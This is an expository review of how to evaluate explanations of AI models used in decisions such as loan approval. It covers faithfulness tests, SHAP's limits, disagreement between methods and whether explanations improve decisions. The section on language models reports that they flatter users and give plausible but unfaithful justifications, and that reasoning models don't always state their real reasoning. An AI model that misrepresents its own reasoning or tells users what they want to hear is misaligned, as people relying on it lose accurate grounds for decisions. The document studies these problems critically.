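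Confidence covers both the model's prediction and the explanation. The model's confidence helps a decision-maker judge whether the model is qualified for this case. Confidence in the explanation matters because current methods can't guarantee that explanations are faithful to the model. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) also lists the certainty of the explanation method separately from the performance of the model. If SHAP estimates the contributions by sampling, the lender could repeat the calculation and report that missed payments added 29 points, give or take 4. That range would cover only the sampling error. If the method wrongly assumes that the inputs are independent, that error recurs in every run and doesn't widen the range.

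Because the director bears the burden of proof, the lender has to store explanations permanently, which makes it harder to give readers control over them. If an officer can change the number of reasons on the screen or try other inputs, the lender has to store what the officer actually looked at, including the settings, because the officer may never have used the explanation in the standard display.

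### Why coherence is not a requirement

A plausibility check depends most on coherence, because laypeople and experts alike can only assess a model's reasons meaningfully by comparing them with what they know. Fresz and colleagues nevertheless leave coherence off the list of requirements. The check consists of this comparison, so a method that guaranteed agreement would make the check worthless.

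Leaving coherence out makes faithfulness more important, because odd reasons can come from a faulty explanation method as well as from a faulty model. An officer can treat odd reasons as evidence about the model only if the lender knows that the method is faithful. Sensible-looking reasons can mislead too. Nauta and colleagues cite research in which some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using any model. People who see the outline of an object highlighted may take it for the model's reason.

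*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer list of seven properties that includes coherence under the name plausibility, meaning that explanations align with human expectations. The other six are brevity, coverage, faithfulness, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Agreement with expectations may be a reasonable aim for explanations that teach people about a subject, but a lender using this list to choose an explanation method for plausibility checks should give that property no weight.

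### Why Fresz and colleagues recommend feature attribution

The ISION judgment does not prescribe any type of explanation. Fresz and colleagues consider feature attributions such as SHAP the simplest aid because SHAP has mathematical guarantees related to faithfulness and completeness, though they add that researchers still dispute the value of these guarantees. They rate similar past cases lower because these need too much interpretation. In their discussion of refused applicants, they argue that counterfactuals give only a very limited account of how the model reached a decision. Since faithfulness is the hardest requirement to meet, they advise using several methods as a plausibility check on the explanation.

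Fresz and colleagues' recommendation doesn't satisfy their own list of requirements. An attribution covers all the inputs, but it doesn't show which changes would alter the outcome, and ordinary Shapley values merge interactions between inputs into single numbers. For refused applicants, they recommend counterfactuals together with attributions. A loan officer has the same need for contrastivity and should get both. Examples shouldn't be dismissed either, because similar cases exposed more of the model's errors than attributions did in an experiment by Chen and colleagues.

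Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that several methods can agree and still be wrong, for instance because they all treat the inputs as independent. If the methods disagree, there is no established way to decide between them. The officer then knows that at least one explanation is unreliable, but still has no explanation to check the prediction with.

### Which task needs which property

Fresz and colleagues derive their requirements for the check as a whole. The table below divides them among the five tasks, a synthesis that no single source contains. An asterisk marks a requirement that Fresz and colleagues don't set for plausibility checks.

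| Task | Information that would answer its question | What the explanation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the model's reasons with one's own knowledge | Which inputs and combinations counted, in which direction and how much | Faithfulness, completeness, consistency, feature complexity, compactness, fit to the reader, confidence in the explanation |
| Checking the model's facts and experience | Every input with its recorded value, how sure the model is, and how many similar cases it learned from | Completeness, confidence in the prediction, some global information* |
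| Weighing the alternatives | Which changes would lead to another outcome | Faithfulness, contrastivity, reader control, continuity* |
| Choosing the action | How likely each outcome is, and which reasons someone could act on | Confidence in the prediction, contrastivity, actionability* |
| Recording the grounds | What the decision-maker saw and how they understood it | Permanent storage, fit to the reader |

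The table includes continuity because robustness helped people answer what-if questions in the study by Nofshin and colleagues. But continuity can be harmful if developers pursue it without regard to the model. Correcting the applicant's missed payments lowers the contribution of her short time in the job from 19.5 points to about 8, because the model treats the two cases differently. A method that gave similar contributions in both cases would be continuous but unfaithful to the model. The lender should therefore ask for continuity only where the model's predictions change gradually.

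An explanation is actionable if it helps its reader decide what to do next. No explanation of the score can fully do this, because the model does not include the costs of a default or the effects of lending less.

A requirement also needs a threshold. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 sources, sorted their measures of explanation quality into 41 groups, and found few with a clear threshold for a good explanation. A lender can see from the table that it needs a faithful explanation but has to decide for itself how faithful is enough. One sensible standard is that the remaining error should be too small to change a decision. An error of 2 points in the effect of the missed payments would hardly matter to the officer, but reporting no effect of gender when there was one would.

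### When requirements conflict

Complete explanations are long. For a model with thirty inputs, the explanation lists thirty contributions, and adding an entry for every pair of inputs brings the total to 465. Fresz and colleagues propose showing each user the most complex explanation that this user can still grasp. Users would control the explanation themselves, for example by choosing how many features to see. They add that this control can lead people to spend more time with an explanation, which makes it more effective.

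This solution works only if users know how much they can understand, and the experiment by Chromik, Eiband and colleagues suggests that they often overestimate it. An officer with forty applications to decide may also choose three reasons because three are quick to read, and a director who wants a deal to go ahead has a motive to choose the version that raises the fewest doubts. The lender could limit the choice by always displaying certain inputs, such as protected attributes and any input that would reverse the decision if it changed. For the loan application, the missed payments and the short time in the job would always appear. But the officer could still hide the high income, and with it the fact that the model gives income so little weight.

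Faithfulness conflicts with understandability in a similar way, because a faithful account of a complex model is itself complex. Fresz and colleagues would accept a simpler account if it makes its simplifications explicit and the person doing the check still finds it plausible. The first condition is useful, because a note that the contributions combine the effects of several inputs would warn the officer against subtracting 29 points from the score. The second is circular, because it treats a favourable result of the check as evidence that the explanation was good enough to use in the check. For example, the three Shapley values look plausible to someone who does not know that missed payments and a new job interact.

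Reporting a model's confidence can conflict with privacy, because a model is often more certain about cases from its training data than about new ones. In a membership inference attack, someone uses this difference to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. For a lender's model, a successful attack would reveal that the person had once borrowed there. Fresz and colleagues raise this problem for explanations given to the people affected, and suggest limiting how many explanations each user can request.

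Limiting how many explanations each person can request slows an attacker, but several people can pool their requests. A limit would also be impractical for loan officers, who need an explanation for every application. Officers can already open the customer files, so ordinary access rules protect those records better than a quota would. The risk to the records returns when an officer passes an explanation on to the applicant. Withholding the model's confidence from the applicant would mean withholding the score as well, because a predicted risk of 0.62 is itself a statement of confidence.

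### How people rank the criteria

Fresz and colleagues derived their list by legal and technical argument, whereas Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), asked people. They took twelve criteria from the literature, which partly overlap with the list by Nauta and colleagues, and defined six contexts in which someone might use an explanation, including improving a model, auditing it, and making decisions with its support.

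In the first survey, 35 experts on explainable AI each considered one application, such as evaluating loans or diagnosing patients, and rated how important each criterion was in each context on a five-point scale. In the second, 32 online workers who owned financial assets completed a training task that explained the criteria, then did the same for an AI system that supports personal investments. The experts' ratings differed significantly between contexts but not between applications. The table gives the average ratings for decision support.

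| Criterion | Experts | End users | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating the model's uncertainty | 4.26 | 4.38 | 4.31 |
| Translucence (being open about the explanation's own limits) | 4.11 | 4.38 | 4.24 |
| Faithfulness | 4.14 | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| Comprehensibility | 3.97 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
| Interactivity (answering follow-up questions) | 4.29 | 3.81 | 4.06 |
| Actionability | 3.91 | 4.03 | 3.97 |
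| Stability (similar explanations for similar cases) | 3.83 | 3.94 | 3.88 |
| Personalisation | 3.43 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Coherence | 3.17 | 3.72 | 3.43 |
| Completeness | 3.11 | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Novelty | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.18 |
| Compactness | 3.31 | 2.84 | 3.09 |

The ranking supports the work of Fresz and colleagues. Uncertainty and translucence, which correspond roughly to confidence in the prediction and confidence in the explanation in their work, are at the top, followed closely by faithfulness. Coherence ranks low, which also fits. The first six criteria are too close together for their order to mean much.

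The two clearly differ on completeness. Fresz and colleagues require it, but Liao and colleagues' respondents ranked it tenth of twelve for decision support, although they ranked it third for auditing a model, with a rating of 4.28. This is partly because the two define completeness differently. Liao and colleagues called an explanation complete if it covers all the components the AI uses or helps people understand many of its recommendations. One expert commented that completeness matters more for understanding the whole system. Fresz and colleagues mean that an explanation covers everything that influenced a single prediction, which the respondents might have rated higher.

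Comprehensibility came fourth and compactness came last. Respondents apparently cared more that an explanation is easy to understand than that it is short. A few well-chosen examples can be easier to understand than a list of numbers, even if they are longer.

These ratings come from people who imagined a situation, and Nofshin and colleagues object that they measure perceived helpfulness, not actual effects on performance. The objection is serious, because most participants who preferred attributions in Chen and colleagues' experiment did better when shown similar cases. The survey is good evidence of what people would miss if an explanation left it out, but it can't establish that they would make worse decisions without it.

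### Criteria for intensive-care triage

In spring 2025, twenty researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to design reusable experiments for evaluating explanations. Their report (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025, in *Explainability in Focus*) starts from the criteria used by Liao and colleagues and criticises those criteria as too technical. It lists reliance, mental load and the joint performance of person and AI among the missing criteria.

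For decision support, the participants designed an experiment in which a bed becomes free in an intensive-care unit and a nurse must choose one of ten patients. The nurse first chooses alone, then sees an AI system's ranking of the patients by urgency and makes a final choice. One group sees only the ranking. Another also sees a counterfactual, which is a change that would make the system rank patient B above patient A. A third sees an attribution, which shows what made the system rank A above B. The system is right in 80 per cent of cases.

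The main criteria are how often nurses choose the right patient and whether they rely on the system appropriately, without following wrong recommendations (over-reliance) or rejecting right ones (under-reliance). An optional test checks whether nurses can predict the system's rankings. Afterwards, nurses report their trust, their satisfaction and how well they think they understood the system.

Both main criteria are necessary. A nurse who accepted every recommendation unread would still choose the right patient 80 per cent of the time, and only the measure of over-reliance would show the problem. That measure needs many cases, because if each nurse made 20 decisions, only four would involve a wrong recommendation. The seminar published this as a study design, without results.

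Stumpf and colleagues disagree with the other two works about what to evaluate. Fresz and colleagues and Liao and colleagues list properties of explanations, whereas the triage criteria mostly concern what happens to the decision. Under the seminar's approach, researchers should still establish that an explanation is faithful and stable before they test it on people. The triage criteria don't include completeness or compactness. Both explanations in the experiment are contrastive, so it could show which one works better but not whether nurses need a contrastive explanation. The design also doesn't display the system's confidence, the criterion that Liao and colleagues' respondents rated highest.

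Permanent storage appears only in Fresz and colleagues' list, because only they start from a person who may have to defend the decision in court. The triage criteria have a related gap, because they count a nurse who follows a correct recommendation for a bad reason as relying on it appropriately. A court applying ISION would ask how the director checked the advice. A decision-maker with a duty to check advice needs evidence of good results in this kind of experiment, but also needs the properties that let them check the advice and prove that they did.

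### What a developer needs instead

A developer looking for defects needs a faithful explanation but can do without several of the other requirements. Fresz and colleagues argue that the explanation need not be complete, since a method that shows only whether the model used a protected attribute can expose a defect. It need not be short, because an expert can search it for suspicious parts. It need not be consistent either, because the developer can run the method several times and may find more defects that way. Proving that a model has no defects is much harder and would require a faithful explanation of the entire model.

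For improving a model, the experts surveyed by Liao and colleagues also rated faithfulness highest, at 4.61, and stability second, at 4.27. They rated interactivity at only 3.33, compared with 4.29 for decision support. Fresz and colleagues consider continuity, their equivalent of stability, unnecessary for finding single defects but necessary when a developer wants to generalise from individual explanations to how the model treats similar cases.

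## How far current explanation methods meet the requirements

Fresz and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods do not fully meet the requirements of any area of law they examined. They see the largest gaps in faithfulness and in estimates of how reliable an explanation is. Faithfulness is hard to measure because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with. Testers therefore change a model's inputs and check whether the prediction responds as the explanation implies.

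### A deletion test

A deletion test starts with the explanation's ranking of the inputs. For the loan, SHAP ranks the missed payments first, the short time in the job second and the high income third. The tester removes the top input, records the new prediction, removes the next one, and so on. If the ranking is faithful, the first removals should change the prediction most.

A model can't run with a blank input, so the tester has to replace each removed input, for instance with an average over other applicants' values. Removing the missed payments lowers the predicted risk from 0.62 to 0.24. Removing the short time in the job as well lowers it to 0.15, and removing the high income too raises it to the overall average of 0.20. If a ranking put the short time in the job first, the first removal would lower the risk only to 0.33, and if it put the high income first, the first removal would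 raise the risk to 0.70. SHAP's ranking passes, but the test is biased towards it because SHAP fills in missing inputs the same way.

The best-known flaw of deletion tests is that they create impossible cases. Suppose a larger model uses age and years in the current job, and an applicant aged 58 has held her job for 30 years. If the tester replaces her age with 22, the model scores someone who started work before she was born. No past loan resembles this case, so the score is arbitrary. A large change in the score may come from the impossible combination and reveal little about how much age mattered.

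A test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") avoids this by deleting the top-ranked inputs from all the data and training a new model on the rest. If accuracy drops sharply, the deleted inputs were important. But the new model is not the one that made the prediction, and it may recover the deleted information from related inputs.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) reports ROAR results for five attribution methods on income and credit data. Scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.394 to 0.401 for income and from 0.374 to 0.383 for credit. For four of the five methods, deleting the first 5 to 10 per cent of inputs from the income data made the model slightly more accurate. The paper concludes that all five methods find comparably important inputs. It also notes that ROAR evaluates a global ranking averaged over many cases, so even a method that clearly scored best might explain a single applicant's score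 badly.

### What complete and linear attributions leave open

Tests might matter less if the mathematics guaranteed faithfulness. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine two of the guarantees that make SHAP attractive. They call a method complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They call it linear if each input in a model without interactions gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

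The theorem assumes that the input in question can vary around its actual value and that some of the comparison cases lie outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the model comes from a class flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are. The invented loan model is too simple for the theorem to apply, because each of its inputs has only two possible values.

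Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any contribution is compatible with any behaviour near the case. Suppose, for example, that two models predict default only from years in the current job, which are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Both models give an applicant with two years a risk of 0.50, and both have an average prediction of 0.30. Because there is only one input, its contribution must equal the whole difference between her risk and the average, which is +20 points in both models. But between one and three years, the risk falls by 5 points a year in one model and rises by 5 points a year in the other. An officer who sees only the +20 can't tell whether another year in the job would lower or raise the applicant's risk.

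The theorem puts this in terms of a yes/no question about the model, such as whether its prediction rises when the input does. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it is no, each taken for the least favourable model. Anyone who answers from the contributions alone faces the limit

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

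Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

Contributions still don't show what the model would predict if an input were different. A loan officer needs to know this when weighing the alternatives, a refused applicant needs it when deciding what to change, and a compliance employee needs a version of it when checking whether the model uses age. Increasing an input with a positive contribution may not raise the prediction, and the model may still use an input whose contribution is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result.

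A theorem about the worst-case model might not matter in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, including one on credit approvals. They tested whether attributions showed which way a prediction would move when an input changed, and whether the prediction was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tables of data, LIME and plain gradients, which measure the response to tiny changes, sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

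These experiments varied each input by up to 10 per cent of its range, and SHAP was not designed to measure the effects of such small changes. It can still correctly show how much each input contributed to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering that question directly, by changing the input and running the model again. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs varied. Suppose the output can't change faster than the inputs do, and a tester wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, five runs have a 92 per cent chance of detecting such a move when a single input is varied. For ten inputs varied together, a similar chance takes about 20,000 runs. An officer who wants to check one specific alternative needs only one run and no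 attribution.

### When an explanation narrows down what the model could be

Methods other than SHAP have such limits too. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what any local explanation adds to the prediction itself. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what its user knows about it. Seeing the prediction excludes every function that would have predicted something else. They call an explanation informative if it excludes enough functions to make the remaining set less complex. They measure complexity by how well the functions in the set can fit random labels.

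This definition excludes explanations that are faithful but useless, such as explaining the score of 0.62 by stating that the model's output was 0.62.

The loan model makes eight predictions, one for each kind of applicant. The score gives the user one of them, and the three contributions give three equations, which leaves four unknowns. A model with thirty yes/no inputs makes over a billion predictions, but its user gets only one score and thirty equations. The table gives the main results that Günther and colleagues prove.

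| Explanation | When it is uninformative | When it is informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The model could be any smooth function | Its slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | The model could be a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | The model could be a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Even for trees of any depth |
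| Counterfactual found by a local search | The model could be a tree of any depth or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score changes slowly and the user sees the new score |
| Counterfactual proven to be the nearest | | Even for trees of any depth and any continuous function |

SHAP fails for deep trees because an applicant's Shapley values depend only on the overall average and on predictions for people who share at least one exact input value with her. If the inputs are detailed numbers, such as income to the cent, hardly anyone shares one. A deep tree's predictions for everyone else could then change in almost any way without changing her explanation.

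An anchor without exceptions and a proven nearest counterfactual are informative because each guarantees the same decision for a whole region of cases. With a proven nearest counterfactual, everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual gets the applicant's decision. Practical counterfactual methods only search for some nearby case with a different outcome, and a closer one may exist. The loan model has only eight kinds of applicant, so a developer can check them all and prove that a counterfactual is the nearest.

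Günther and colleagues consider the objection that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, not reveal the rest of the model. They answer that every method probes the model at other points to compute its explanation, and that nobody can judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. The objection still has some force for a plausibility check, because an officer can learn from the contributions how this score differs from the average without learning anything about other applicants. But whether missed payments should count more than four times as much as a high income is a general question. An officer who takes the contributions as the model's general policy draws the kind of conclusion that Günther and colleagues show to be unsafe.

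Their framework establishes whether an explanation carries information, but it can't yet measure how much. They note that gradients can be informative for some powerful models, such as accurate image classifiers whose outputs change slowly enough as the input varies. They want developers to disclose how simple or stable a model is, or to explain a whole neighbourhood of inputs at once. Without such additions, they find it hard to imagine that current local methods are appropriate for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses.

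### How often methods disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Researchers often measure their agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods rank the inputs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compares six methods. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5.

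The strongest and weakest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a correlation of 0.90 and agreed on the direction of an input's effect 92 per cent of the time. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an image, had a correlation of 0.001. The correlations differ partly because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a small number of patches, while the other two ranked every pixel.

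Later work finds that agreement between explanation methods also depends on what the model predicts. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) tested methods on relational databases, which store data in linked tables. Most methods agreed well when the model predicted a number and markedly less when it predicted a category. The type of neural network affected agreement less. A model that approves or refuses loans predicts a category, so its lender should expect more disagreement.

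Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose a lender's model adds 30 points to the risk of anyone with missed payments, and receives data on reminder letters but does not use it. One applicant in ten has missed payments, and exactly those applicants have received letters. The model puts the risk of an applicant with both at 27 points above the average.

SHAP can divide these 27 points in two ways, depending on how it fills in unknown inputs. The usual version draws each unknown input from all applicants, as if the inputs were independent, and gives missed payments all 27 points and the letters none. The other version draws only from applicants who match the known inputs. Because the letters imply missed payments, this version gives the two inputs 13.5 points each. Both versions follow the Shapley formula exactly. The usual version describes what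 the model computes, but it requires scoring impossible applicants who have letters and no missed payments. The other version uses only real combinations of inputs, at the expense of giving points to the letters, which the model does not use.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between two methods is informative only if both compare the case with the same baseline, and fill in missing inputs and alter inputs in the same way. The first step of its protocol is to check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features.

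### Whether agreement can replace proof of faithfulness

Consilience, or agreement between methods, is of little use as a substitute for proven faithfulness unless the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose two methods each misrepresent the model in 30 per cent of cases, and two wrong explanations always match. If the errors are independent, both methods are right in 49 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 9 per cent, so an explanation on which they agree is right 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose a shared assumption misleads both methods in the same 25 per cent of cases, and each method alone is wrong in another 5 per cent. Both are then right in 65 per cent of cases, and an explanation on which they agree is right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for either method alone.

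The methods that agree most tend to work in similar ways. LIME and KernelSHAP both alter the inputs and fit a simple linear model to the results, so their correlation of 0.90 on images is weak evidence that either is right. Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem in theory either. Günther and colleagues state that if each explanation in a set is uninformative, so is the set, however large.

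There is no accepted rule for choosing between methods that disagree, so an officer may be tempted to keep the explanation that makes more sense. Reasons chosen this way could no longer count as evidence about the prediction. Averaging the explanations is no better. In the reminder letter example, it would give missed payments about 20 points and the letters 7, which answers neither question.

Defenders of consilience can reply that disagreement between methods is a useful warning. Fresz and colleagues mention that using several methods together can help to spot errors, and a lender who knows that an explanation is doubtful is better off than one who trusts it by mistake. But a warning has to be selective. If the median correlation is below 0.5, an officer who investigated every prediction with a correlation under 0.5 would investigate at least half of them, mostly because the methods answer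 different questions.

The warning is more useful if the lender compares only methods that should give the same answer and reacts only to differences that could change a decision. Two estimates of the same Shapley values should match, and if they don't, the lender needs more samples. If the two versions of SHAP give different results, some inputs carry the same information. If the methods give different answers about what would happen after a change, the officer can run the model with the changed input to find out. None of this requires expert knowledge of the case, so the lender's developers should do it before an explanation reaches the officer.

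### Error ranges for explanations

The simplest error range for an attribution covers only sampling error, which arises because SHAP can't try every order of the inputs when there are many. In the loan model, missed payments add 20, 20, 40, 18, 38 and 38 points in the six possible orders. The average is 29 and the standard deviation is 9.7. If a program drew 25 orders at random, it could report a 95 per cent range of

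$$29 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{9.7}{\sqrt{25}} \approx 29 \pm 4$$

With 2,500 orders, the range would shrink to 29 ± 0.4. An officer could use the range to decide whether two contributions really differ.

A narrow range can still give false confidence. In the reminder-letter example, the usual version of SHAP gives missed payments 27 points in every order, so its range has no width. With 2,500 orders, the other version gives 13.5 ± 0.5. Each range is correct for its own version of the question, but an officer who saw only one could not tell from it that the other existed.

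Sampling ranges also leave out the choice of model. A lender could often have trained a different model that predicts equally well but whose predictions have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that agreed in their predictions and found that 35.4 per cent of the pairs had a rank correlation below 0.5 between their explanations, plus or minus about 31 percentage points because the data sets differed so much. The share was above 60 per cent for a text data set with 856 features and below 20 per cent for a data set on banknotes with four. The paper attributes the differences to interactions between features that decision trees can use but linear models can't.

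Correlated inputs make this worse, because a model can rely on either of two inputs that carry the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) claim in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When explanations of two models disagree in this way, each may still describe its own model correctly. But the disagreement shows that the reasons describe the model the lender happened to train, and an officer should not read them as facts about the applicant.

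Fresz and colleagues ask for an estimate of an explanation's reliability, which a sampling range does not provide. To calibrate such an estimate, a developer would need many cases in which the true explanation is known, and these exist only for invented or very simple models. An estimate calibrated on those models may fail for complex ones, where it is most needed.

Günther and colleagues propose a more modest addition, which they call a locally stable explanation. It includes a limit on how fast the explanation can change within a specified distance of the case. For example, a lender might guarantee that no contribution changes by more than 1 point for incomes within $2,000 of the applicant's. They prove that this addition makes gradients informative for functions whose slope has a known limit, even though gradients alone are not. An officer could check such a guarantee by rerunning the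 explanation for a slightly different applicant, but could not check "90 per cent sure the explanation is right" that way.

### Models that explain themselves

A lender can avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations by using a model that people can read. As Fresz and colleagues put it, such a model is by definition a complete explanation of itself. Günther and colleagues recall that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called in 2019 for an end to separate explanations of complex models because they can be "misleading and often wrong". In a small decision tree, the officer can follow the questions from top to bottom. In an additive model, each input adds its own points, and a curve for each input shows how many points each value adds.

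The curves matter more than the points for one applicant. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if the curves can be jagged enough, although it exactly reproduces each applicant's points, measured from the average. An officer who knows that an income of $41,250 lowers the risk by 5 points can infer nothing about an income of $41,300 if the curve can jump between them, unless the officer sees the whole curve. Disclosing the entire model makes the lender's explanation faithful, and an officer who sees only the points for a single case loses much of that advantage.

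A readable model may predict less well. The additive model closest to the invented loan model starts at a risk of 0.20, adds 0.20 for missed payments and 0.10 for a short time in the job, and subtracts 0.05 for a high income. It gives the applicant a risk of 0.45, so the lender approves the loan, but it leaves out the extra risk of having both problems at once. Adding 0.20 for that combination raises the applicant's risk to 0.65, close to the original model's 0.62, and the model is still short enough to read. With thirty inputs, the few combinations that matter are harder to find, and including every combination would make the model unreadable.

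Readable models help most with comparing reasons, because the officer no longer has to wonder whether an odd reason comes from a faulty explanation. They also make it easier to weigh alternatives, since the officer can follow another branch of the tree or replace one number in the sum. They help less with the other three tasks. Like a separate explanation, a readable model can't show whether the recorded facts are true, what a default would cost or why the officer found the prediction convincing. But a tree could display how many past borrowers ended up on the same branch, which would help the officer judge how much data on similar cases the model learned from.

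Being able to read a model also does not mean that people notice its mistakes. In the apartment experiments, seeing the formula initially made participants less likely to correct an obviously inflated price.

### Language models' explanations of their own answers

A large language model can answer a question and explain its answer in the same reply. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls these texts self-explanations and describes them as "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Unlike self-explanations, narratives in which a language model puts SHAP values into words at least start from a separate calculation.

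Self-explanations are convincing partly because developers train language models to produce coherent and helpful text. The models also tend to agree with their users, so the reasons they give often match what the reader already believes. The usual measures of plausibility add to this impression, since they rely on people's ratings or on comparison with text written by a person, often without considering the reader's expertise. For example, medical terms may impress a layperson even when a doctor would recognise the explanation as nonsense.

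Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. A language model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to a record of how it produced that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. A model can also produce a coherent justification for an answer that came from a bias, an invented fact or a tendency to please the user.

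Yanda Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to reason step by step don't always state the reasoning behind their answers. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues argued for self-explanations because they help to predict a model's behaviour. These findings are compatible, since an explanation may improve predictions on average and still omit the influence that decided a particular case. That omission matters for a plausibility check, which concerns the particular case.

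Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that the usual faithfulness tests work poorly for language models. A tester deletes the words that the explanation cites and checks whether the answer changes. But the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model may also keep its answer after the cited words are deleted, because it relies on what it learned in training. For example, it can still label a review as positive or negative when no word expressing an opinion is left.

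Some of these objections are stronger than others. Random variation and sensitivity to punctuation are reasons to repeat each test many times and to compare deleting the cited words with deletions that shouldn't matter, but they don't make testing pointless. If removing the supposed reasons for an answer doesn't change it, that is evidence that the explanation was unfaithful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

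Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They suggest three uses for language models. A model could translate a faithful but technical explanation into plain language, with fixed formats and a verification step to catch invented claims. It could present arguments for a person to evaluate, for example by giving a doctor the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaving the decision to the doctor. Or several models could argue for different views, so that the person considers more than one. They offer this as a position and have not tested it.

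They insist that usefulness does not replace faithfulness, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This requirement suits the translation of technical explanations, where a wording error misrepresents the model. It suits their suggestion to treat self-explanations as arguments less well, because a reader can check a language model's argument, like a lawyer's opinion, without knowing how it was reached. If the text states that the applicant changed jobs in March and that her contract is temporary, the officer can check both claims in the file.

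An argument of this kind can support a recommendation to refuse the loan if its claims are true and lead to that conclusion. But it can't support a score of 0.62 from a separate statistical model, because no fact in the file shows why the score should be 0.62 rather than 0.45. To understand the score, the officer needs to know how the statistical model weighs the facts, and a language model without access to that calculation can only produce a guess.

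## Whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer can receive a faithful, complete and readable explanation and still make the same decisions as before. Whether explanations improve decisions also depends on what they are compared with. Suppose officers are right 70 per cent of the time alone, 76 per cent with the model's score, and 78 per cent with the score and an explanation, while the model alone is right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation raises the officers' accuracy by two percentage points, but the lender would do better to follow the model. Much of the apparent disagreement among researchers arises because some ask whether explanations help people decide better than they do with the score alone, while others ask whether people with explanations decide better than the model.

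### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok and Weld set the higher standard, complementary performance, in which person and model together do better than either alone. They argue that an explanation can help achieve this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the model's answer. In their main example, an AI system has to say whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. If it answers yes without an explanation, a person can either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can trace the line in a few seconds and needs to search the maze only when the line runs through a wall. Many hard problems in computer science also take very long to solve, although a solution is quick to check.

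Verification can make even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labelling task with 1,000 possible labels, on which one person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI only 10 per cent. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, the person accepts those and labels the other images alone. Together they are right in

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$$

or 82 per cent of cases, more than either achieves alone. Someone who is right half the time would reach 55 per cent in the same way.

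Most explanations let a person verify the AI's answer only partly. If the AI draws a faulty path through a maze, the person can see that its argument fails, but another path to the exit may exist. A path that is 90 per cent complete might still save enough work to help. If the person has to find the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect a path to the recommended exit to help little, because the person still has to measure the way to the other two. They expect an improvement only if the AI draws the shortest path to each of the three.

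A loan decision has no counterpart to the path. Psychologists who study groups have a related idea, demonstrability, which is how far a member who has found the right answer can prove it to the others. It requires, among other things, that the group have enough information to solve the problem. A loan officer doesn't, because nothing in the file settles whether the applicant will repay. The officer can verify only the inputs, such as whether the applicant really missed payments.

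Fok and Weld also think that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. They are right about the maze, since a valid path proves the answer correct even if the AI guessed first and drew the path afterwards. But the contributions of +29, +19.5 and −6.5 points prove nothing about the applicant and are useful only as a description of the model, so they have to be faithful to it.

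### Twenty-nine tasks

To support the theory, Fok and Weld compiled a table of results from earlier experiments on 29 tasks in which an AI system advised people and explained its advice.

| Result | Number of tasks | Did the explanation allow verification? |
|---|---|---|
| No complementary performance | 21 | No |
| Complementary performance, but also without explanations | 3 | No |
| Complementary performance with explanations | 5 | Yes |

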